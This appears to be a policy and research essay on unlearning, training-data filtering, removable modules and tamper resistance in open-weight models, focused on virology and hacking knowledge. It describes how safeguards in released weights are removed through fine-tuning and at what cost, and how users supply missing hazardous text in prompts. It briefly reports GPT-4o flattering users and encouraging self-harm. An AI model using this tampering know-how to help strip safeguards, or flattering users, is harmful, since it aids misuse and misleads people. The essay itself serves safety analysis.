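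Ununlearning, in which a user reintroduces removed information through a prompt, hardly matters for a phone number, since anyone who pastes in the number already has it. It matters more for virology, because a user may have a paper without understanding it, and the model can explain it and apply it to a new problem. Removing the paper from the training data leaves that skill in place. Suppression can work better here, because RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text even in a prompt, at least until somebody reverses the change.

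Still, the user has to know which text is missing and be able to get it. An expert could probably do both, but a beginner might not know what to look for. So ununlearning is a stronger objection to the claim that removing knowledge makes a model safe than to the claim that it helps.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests about general skill

Hacking is a useful test of how far a skill depends on particular training data, because researchers can check directly whether an attack on a test system works. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw this ability rise steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material mixed into general data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. For the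 public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test that gives a model up to three attempts to exploit each of several recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version, trained without it, solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score rose by 57.2 points with the material and by 47.7 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained after the cuts.

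This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill. A model has to understand what a program does to find a flaw in it, and it needs the same understanding to repair the flaw. If that is right, a forget set for hacking would have to include much of programming.

But the experiment doesn't show how a model would perform if it had never seen any security material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts left in place whatever K3 had already learned about security. The filter may also have missed some material. The test may understate the difference between the two versions, because the one without the cuts was close to a perfect score. The share of unsolved tasks doubled with the cuts, from 9.5% to 19%, and harder tasks might have separated the versions further.

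Outsiders can test the published weights, but they can't repeat the comparison without the other version. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2026) jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3. A similar assessment of both versions of K3.1 Pro would be much better evidence than a developer's own test.

Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). On Moonshot's own test, the cuts put K3.1 Pro below a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. The cuts made a difference by that standard, but they did not make the model harmless.

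### What multiple-choice scores measure

Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for biological weapons, so researchers mostly rely on multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP. Anthropic used such questions to test pretraining data filtering (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

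Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they measure it against the original model's margin over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Assuming the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it went from knowing about 12% of the answers to about 8%. Its general abilities did not drop significantly. The result is encouraging, but the model knew little about the subject to begin with, and the researchers did not test whether further training or prompting could restore the lost knowledge.

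Their difficulties with classifiers bear more directly on premise 2. They tried six methods of identifying harmful documents. A large language model given a written definition of harm did best on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second step to the filter they eventually chose, filtering no longer lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions and even raised it slightly. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A regulator who required removal would also have to define harm in writing, and might find it just as hard.

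Multiple-choice scores are a weak measure of hazard even when the filter works. Recognising the right answer among four is much easier than planning a project. Anthropic's later study of neurons also found that a model can fail to give the right letter from A to D while still ranking the correct answer first. An average score doesn't show which knowledge is gone, so a model could lose dozens of minor facts and keep the one that matters most. The questions also barely test whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed, which may be what a beginner needs most.

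### Knowledge confined to removable weights

Developers who filter training data must decide whether to keep each document before training starts. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since tried letting a model learn the sensitive material, but only in a part of the weights that the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small group of components in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model also trained on some other articles with those weights switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did, and compared it with models that had lost biology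 in other ways.

| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two thirds as much text as learning it the first time. The model with deleted weights had no advantage over the filtered models in learning biology. Deleting the weights comes much closer to removing the knowledge than RMU does, and it required only about 5% to 6% more computation.

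The method also works when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, while leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, they seemed to absorb most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. A developer may therefore need good examples of a subject rather than a complete list of documents, which makes premise 2 easier to satisfy. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons knowledge is from biology.

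*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each of the four can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 possible versions. In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject.

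Roland and colleagues measured what remained by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it could predict text on the removed subject equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, that point was 60% of the way through training for GRAM and 85% for filtering. GRAM was clearly better, but 60% is still far from zero, because much of the ability to predict a virology paper comes from general English and general science. This general ability also grows with model size. The researchers note that larger models remain better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, even though they fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

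The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, and they measured how well models predicted text, not how much practical help the models could give. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a field such as virology, if a government is willing to lose the field's useful knowledge too, but much less plausible for the ability to cause harm with biology.

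### Whether a partial loss is enough

Imperfect safety measures can still be worthwhile. If a project needs ten steps and a beginner with a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the project succeeds about 35% of the time. If removing knowledge from the model lowers the rate for each step to 80%, the project succeeds about 11% of the time. A modest loss of knowledge could therefore matter a great deal to someone who can't recognise or correct the model's mistakes, but much less to an expert who can.

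The value of removing only some of a model's knowledge also depends on how easily a user can try again. If all the tasks in Moonshot's test were equally hard and each attempt were independent, which is unrealistic, the cuts would have lowered the success rate of a single attempt from about 54% to 42%. A fourth attempt would bring the released model to 89%, almost the rate that the version without the cuts achieved in three. An attacker can often repeat a software attack within minutes, but a failed laboratory experiment may waste weeks and materials. Partial removal is therefore more promising for virology than for hacking.

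Governments have to weigh this benefit against the harm to people who use the same knowledge for protection. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues cite an earlier filter that caught 98% of the hazardous biology it targeted, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data. In cybersecurity, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Making a model worse at finding flaws would also make it less useful for those checks.

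Removable modules could reduce this problem, because a developer could leave the virology module on for an approved biosecurity laboratory and delete it for everyone else. But someone would have to decide who gets approval. A large vaccine company could probably get it easily, while a student or a small laboratory in a poorer country might not.

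## Unlearning and tamper resistance in decisions to release model weights

A developer must control a model's weights to give an approved laboratory one version and everyone else another. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves and withstand modification by anyone who downloads them. Premise 4, that a removed item stays out when someone modifies the model, therefore matters more for the decision to release weights than for any other.

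### What a developer gives up by publishing

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 an update made the company's hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and sometimes encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI couldn't recall those copies even if it took down the download page.

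A publisher can supply a filter with the weights, but users can easily switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a filter still helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little more protection, because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, people have shared thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making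 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Resistance as an attacker's budget

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into the weights survives deliberate modification of the model. No safeguard survives everything, since someone with enough data and computing power can undo any of them. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful modification sufficiently difficult. Resistance is therefore best stated as a budget:

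resistance = the lowest cost, over all possible attacks, of restoring the ability to a chosen level.

Suppose there are three ways to restore a model's virology knowledge, which cost $50,000, $8,000 and $300. The model's resistance is $300, because a sensible attacker will choose the cheapest. Researchers who had tried only the first two would have reported $8,000. Further testing can only lower such an estimate, which is a good reason to be cautious about figures from a defence's own inventors.

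Researchers usually measure an attack's budget in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The attacks of about 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) each took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 if each processor costs $3 an hour to rent. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

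Obtaining suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than the harmless substitutes used in research. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would hinder attackers much. The difficulty would probably deter a lone beginner more than a government or a well-funded group.

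The risk from retraining also depends on the type of item, as it does when a user supplies missing text in a prompt. Anyone who trains a phone number or a novel back into a model must already have it, but an attacker can train a model on virology papers without understanding them. Leaving data out of the training set therefore solves most of the problem for phone numbers and novels, but only part of it for virology.

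### How purpose-built defences have fared

Researchers have designed dozens of methods to make safeguards last. Some simulate an attacker during training and adjust the weights so that the attack fails. Others use unlearning to try to disrupt harmful knowledge more deeply. Papers proposing such defences often report that the defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

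In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had purpose-built defences. They tuned each attack to each model and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. This is much better evidence than a comparison of published claims, because earlier evaluations used different attacks and measures. However, it tested whether models would still refuse harmful requests, and a model that never learned virology could start accepting every request and still give poor answers.

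### What *Deep Ignorance* tested

O'Brien and colleagues studied that kind of model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered biology related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filter had two stages:

1. An AI model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for these terms and passed over 90% of documents without further checks.
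2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and judged which ones really concerned the unwanted subject.

The stronger version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first had flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part. A milder version used the classifier in the final part and removed about 5% of documents there. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, so they also lost harmless science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

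They measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge. A model could score 46% on these just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

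The researchers then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, as in the relearning experiments described earlier, but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

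Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's ability to use the abstract, so the two safeguards complemented each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and supplied the abstract, and anyone with the weights can do both.

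O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. Human experts search better than beginners, so much depends on whether a model that knows no virology can search for the right papers as well as one that does. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The models were small, weaker than comparable open models, and not trained to hold conversations. Filtering seems to work less well against tendencies such as producing abusive text, perhaps because that takes little precise knowledge. Adding false biology to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

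### Whether filtered models really learn more slowly

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same reduction in biology data, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. A model can still learn a subject from half of the documents about it, so this result does not directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it shows that a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence of protection unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what effect that had.

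A more serious challenge came in October 2026 from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They start from the fact that two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. If an attacker can convert one set into the other, any guarantee based only on what the model knows must satisfy

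guaranteed steps ≤ steps needed by the fastest-learning equivalent version.

They also constructed a simple model that holds no information about the target answers but learns them in a single step. Even complete removal (premise 3) therefore doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow (premise 4).

Rosati and colleagues then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After a conversion that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the strongly filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. A different conversion made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

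The retest shows that the original gap in learning speed can't be taken as a direct measure of missing knowledge. It is weaker evidence that filtering is useless, because it covered only a few hundred steps, with three runs of each attack. The filtered model still trailed on questions outside its training set, though with so few runs this could be chance. The main comparison was between a converted filtered model and an unconverted unfiltered one, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker made the best choice for each.

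Some evidence also suggests that filtering becomes more useful as models grow. *DETER* (November 2026) cites work in which removing individual tokens rather than whole documents had a stronger effect in larger models. *DETER* also explores whether developers could use the excluded text to make a model harder to train on the subject, instead of discarding it. Until someone repeats the *Deep Ignorance* tests on a large modern model with the kind of attack Rosati and colleagues used, the 10,000-step figure is best read as the result of one set of attacks, not as a guarantee.

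### What developers report and how experts rate the safeguards

Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after someone had deliberately modified it. The documents for a further set of image and video models, including some that people often use for deepfakes, reported no such tests. Developers may have done work they didn't describe, and the survey ended in October 2025. Moonshot's later decision to cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data is an example of data selection, the safeguard developers already reported most often.

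Expert assessments mostly favour acting before or during training. The UK AI Security Institute rates data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important measures. It says that no current method offers "hard guarantees" of safety, and lists keeping the weights private as an option for high-risk systems.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, set out a similar view after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They described data curation as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release, and made tamper-resistant unlearning a research priority because earlier attempts had generally fallen short. They also urged governments to prepare for misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report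 2026* also warns that people can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models, that developers can't reverse a release, and that the gap in ability between open and closed models has narrowed.

These assessments are less independent than they look. Stephen Casper was joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, led the 2026 review and was a lead writer of the Singapore priorities. The UK institute also helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*. The assessments' favourable conclusions about data curation rely heavily on the experiments in that paper, and they all appeared before Rosati and colleagues' retest.

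### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI did not claim that the safeguards in gpt-oss would hold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assumes that determined attackers could remove them, and asks two questions about what would follow:

- Could an attacker train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking? In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats.
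- Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

The biology version answered written questions very well but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High", on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests. The version trained for hacking came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level puzzles. No model tested completed any of the simulated attacks on a whole network. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached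 "High" in either field.

Existing open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba came close to the modified gpt-oss on most biology tests. In tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. The rival models had not received the same special training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

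Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. The method was a much more demanding test than checking whether the published model refuses bad requests, and a million-dollar budget represents a serious attacker far better than a few hundred training steps do. However, OpenAI chose the threshold itself and made the final decision, and attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as copies of the model exist.

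The test also did not measure tamper resistance; it supported release because the model did not seem dangerous enough to withhold, even without safeguards. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. The Singapore priorities noted that leading companies had begun to rate their closed models as "High" risk for biological and cyber misuse, and estimated that open models were three to 12 months behind. A developer that wants to publish a model above the threshold would need safeguards that withstand tampering, or a different argument for release.

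### Arguments over release

Özcan and colleagues see lasting safeguards as one part of making openness safe. They acknowledge that critics find unlearning and tamper-resistant designs either too damaging or too easy to get around, but think it is far too early to dismiss them. They want more investment in these methods, along with better preparation for misuse and common standards for release. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same three researchers, would allow a release only given credible evidence that the developer can effectively reduce the risks. Under that rule, a developer could not yet publish a dangerous model because a method looked promising, though that promise would be a reason to fund more research.

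The technical evidence supports that rule's caution. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. They value open models for research and for spreading power more widely, so they don't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. But tests by a safeguard's own inventors, on a small model and against a limited set of attacks, can't yet justify publishing weights that would be dangerous without that safeguard.

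Others think the decision should depend on how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published a report advising against restricting the open weights then available. The agency considered restricting them and actively promoting openness, but chose a middle course in which the government would monitor the technology by collecting and evaluating evidence, and be ready to restrict access to particular models if necessary. It admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report's statement that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

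The strength of this approach is that it avoids withholding a model when an equally capable one is already available, which would protect nobody and deny the model's benefits to researchers and small companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that restricting access may undermine safety, though it accepts that people can cheaply remove a model's guardrails. It proposes several layers of protection instead, including tests before release and ways of tracing what a model has produced.

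Comparing a new model with those already available has a weakness, which is that the baseline moves as new models come out. Özcan and colleagues make this criticism of the gpt-oss decision, and OpenAI's account illustrates it. The company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with one DeepSeek model, then added two stronger rivals released during the testing, which made gpt-oss look less exceptional. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Ten releases that each add one point would all pass, and together they would add ten. Measuring from a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any AI model, would show the total increase. But it would also count risks created by the first nine developers against the tenth.

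### Evidence and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could find out whether filtering slows relearning in large models, what good training data would cost an attacker, and whether a modified model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones. They could also measure how soon a comparable open model usually appears after a developer withholds its own. The argument from added risk would be much stronger if the gap were a few weeks than if it were two years.

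Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same risk estimates, and more experiments on unlearning would not resolve them. Suppose all sides agreed that publishing a model's weights would raise the chance of a serious biological attack over the next decade from 1% to 1.1%. One person might accept that increase for the sake of cheaper medicine and independent research. Another might refuse because the victims would have no say and nobody could reverse the decision.

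The dispute over who should bear the burden of proof is also about values, although it often sounds like one about evidence. NTIA would leave weights open until monitoring revealed a specific danger, while *Beyond the Binary* would require developers to show first that they could control the risks. NTIA's approach is reasonable for a model that would be fairly harmless without any safeguards. It is much harder to defend for a model that depends on its safeguards, because by the time monitoring detected that they had failed, no one could recall the copies.

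## Rules that work even if unlearning stays unreliable

A duty to remove an item from a model makes sense only if all six premises hold for that item, and they rarely do for large language models already in use. Lawmakers can instead require something easier than removal, require earlier action, or require only a serious attempt at removal.

### Results and efforts

French law distinguishes a duty to achieve a result from a duty to use proper means. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel breaks that promise if it never arrives, however hard the courier tried. A doctor promises careful treatment, not a cure, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor was careless.

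A duty to remove an item from a model's weights and a duty to keep it out of a chatbot's answers are both duties of result, but the first depends on all six premises and the second on fewer. For the second, someone must be able to say what counts as the item (premise 2), outsiders must be able to check the answers (premise 5), and the cost must be acceptable (premise 6). A filter can satisfy this duty even if the weights still contain the item. Premise 4 matters only if users can modify the model or switch off the filter.

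A duty to take reasonable steps requires even less. The developer must know roughly what to look for, the steps must be affordable, and an outsider must be able to check that the developer took them. Nobody has to show that the steps worked. But a developer could take every step and still leave someone's phone number in the model.

Bogen and colleagues recommend this kind of duty, which they call "reasonable best efforts". They doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon. A regulator might therefore expect a company to remove specified training data and suppress related outputs, but not seek a massive fine if an output still resembled the data. They also warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", citing a comparison by the computer scientist Ed Felten. A toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can do little besides make toast, and nobody has found a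 way to build a general-purpose computer that lacks just one use.

The advice is sensible for a phone number or a novel, where one leak does limited harm. It is much less suitable for virology knowledge in an open-weight model, because the public gains little from knowing that the developer tried. It also leaves "reasonable" undefined. A court can consult professional standards for doctors, but developers have no settled standard for unlearning, so a vague duty would let each company write its own.

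CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) suggests some of what the duty could require. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. It would turn the avoid, remove and protect steps of the draft Article 9(5) on sensitive data into a duty that applies throughout a model's life, rather than a rigid sequence. It argues that deleting one record from a dataset before training costs almost nothing, while deleting it afterwards may mean retraining the model for millions of dollars.

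By that reasoning, a company that skipped the cheap step shouldn't be able to plead that the expensive one is now disproportionate, and a regulator could reject this common excuse. But CERRE would also accept "equivalent measures delivering comparable protection" in place of full retraining. It concedes that a filter leaves the data in the model, where an attacker may still extract it, so whether the protection is comparable depends on who is attacking. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the project or contributed to it, although CERRE says its authors worked independently.

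### Duties before training

A law can require developers to respect opt-outs, filter their training data and keep records of what they used. These duties largely do not depend on premises 3 and 4, because the model never learns from the excluded documents. They also make premise 5 much easier to satisfy, since an auditor can search a dataset.

The EU already has part of this. Copyright owners can opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. The official template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but not individual pages, so it is almost no help to someone who wants to know whether a model learned her phone number.

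A searchable record of a model's training data would let people check whether it contains their private details. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already offers a tool that finds exact matches between its models' answers and their training data. For private details, the developer would have to limit what such a tool returns. For example, it could let people submit a phone number and report only whether it appears, so that strangers couldn't browse the dataset for other people's numbers.

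Filtering is cheap, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. But these duties do nothing about models that already exist. Opt-outs also tend to cover sources rather than content, so a novelist can opt out a personal website, but the book may still enter the dataset from a pirate library. Tse and colleagues also point out that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which abilities, so a filter for virology has to remove more than necessary or risk removing too little.

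### Output duties with a set test

For a hosted chatbot, a regulator could set a test in advance: so many prompts, in these languages, with these kinds of trickery, and a maximum number of leaks. The number of prompts determines what a pass means. If the true leak rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

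A chatbot that passes 3,000 prompts without a leak therefore probably leaks on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. If users ask a million such questions, it could still leak nearly 1,000 times. A regulator should choose n with the expected traffic in mind.

*Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst, 2026), the European Law Institute's response to the Digital Omnibus, presents a legal basis for such a duty. The institute's draft Article 88d would treat a chatbot's answer as personal data whenever people can reasonably relate it to an identifiable person, whether or not the developer trained on that person's data. The provider would be responsible if the system generates the information systematically and did not get it from a source beyond the provider's control.

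This draft would end the argument about whether a model "contains" an invented crime, because the duty applies to the model's answers. But it doesn't define "systematically". A chatbot that gives the same wrong date of birth every time would clearly qualify, while one that makes up a different crime for each user might not. A standard test could make the term measurable, for instance by asking the same question 200 times.

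The main weakness of any published test is that developers can train their models to pass it. A regulator could keep some of the prompts secret and write new ones each year. Bogen and colleagues expect that regulators would judge suppression by how hard the information is to extract, which would require paying people to try to extract it as well as running a fixed list of prompts. Passing the test means little for an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the filter.

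### Models built for deletion

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model from parts that a developer can take out. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. For each of seven collections that stood in for private data, such as news, they then froze the public model and trained one extra module on 50 billion tokens. When the combined model runs, a component called a router scores the modules for each token and picks the best few:

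output = sum over the chosen modules of (router's weight for the module × the module's output).

To delete a collection, the developer deletes its module and the matching row of the router. No other module was trained on that collection, so nothing needs retraining. This method resembles SISA, the sharded training method described earlier, but it sorts the data by owner and keeps a single working model. The guarantee has a small gap in the best-scoring version, where the researchers also tuned the router on public pages chosen for their resemblance to the private collections. That choice could leave a faint trace of a deleted collection.

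When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8 points over 24 tasks, moderately below the 51.5 scored by a similar model trained without restrictions on all the data. That model took about twice as much computation to train, and with equal computation it scored 46.3. Running several modules at once also takes more computation. One version needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model of 7 billion parameters.

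The weak point of this design is how much data each module holds. If a publisher's novels share one module, removing a single novel means dropping them all or retraining the module. Reviews that quote the novel and phone numbers scraped from ordinary web pages are in the public part, which nobody can switch off. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) describes a finer division, with everything specific to one user kept in a file outside the shared weights, so the developer can remove that information by deleting the file. This would help a customer who told a chatbot her number, but not someone whose number the developer scraped.

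Removable modules suit virology better, because a whole field is about the right size for a module. Roland and colleagues estimate that their modules could provide five versions of a model, each with different knowledge, for a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. The modules resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into modules that the developer leaves out of the public release. The method still applies a light round of RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, after the modules are removed, so some of the knowledge presumably remains in the rest of the model.

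### Facts kept in an external store

Developers train a limited-memory language model to query a database whenever it needs a fact, so its weights mostly store patterns of language rather than facts. A clerk could then delete a phone number from a row in that database, as in the hospital's records.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether deleted facts really disappear. They put each question to the same model under three conditions:

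1. The database is complete, and the model can use it.
2. The fact is missing under all its listed names, but the model can still use the rest of the database.
3. The fact is missing, and the model can't use the database at all.

A correct answer under the third condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. A correct answer under the second condition but not the third must have relied on other entries.

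In 12,228 tests, the model produced the deleted answer from its weights alone 0.11% of the time. With the database switched on, it produced the answer in 0.7% of tests on its own database, and in 13.6% on one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with related entries to make deletion difficult. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model retrieved the answer from an entry about the "seat of government". Rewording the question made little difference.

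The hard part of deletion thus moves from premise 3 back to premise 2. Somebody still has to decide which entries amount to the same fact, but this is far easier in a database than in a model's weights. The evidence comes from one model with 382 million parameters and covers only simple facts in English. Even with a complete database, the model gave exactly the right answer only about 33% to 46% of the time. A skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, also can't be stored as a database row.

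### Deletion at the next full training run

The CNIL already lets developers collect deletion requests and retrain periodically, and the European Law Institute's draft Article 88c would write a similar rule into the GDPR. Under the draft, if removal takes disproportionate effort, the developer would have to block the data from outputs without undue delay, then remove the data as soon as this becomes proportionate, "such as upon the next major revision of the system or model". According to Wendehorst, the acceptable interval should depend on how people use the model, how many requests are waiting and how well the temporary filter works.

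The main drawback is the wait for the person who objects. Suppose a developer begins a full training run every 12 months, fixes the dataset at the start and releases the model four months later. Someone who objects at a random moment will wait 10 months on average and up to 16, compared with California's 45-day deadline.

The phrase "major revision" leaves a loophole, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a major release, but it retained whatever Kimi K3 had learned. A company could release such revisions for years without removing anything. The rule should refer to the next model trained from scratch, set a deadline and require the company to retire the old model. It should also cover text that the old model generated, because developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones.

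### Payment instead of removal

Nobody can stop people copying songs at home, so many European countries add a levy to blank discs, phones or hard drives and pass the money to authors. A similar scheme for AI would not depend on premise 3 or 4, because it would accept that the works stay in the model. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed such a scheme. Under its proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, authors could not refuse, and developers would pay royalties set as a share of their revenue.

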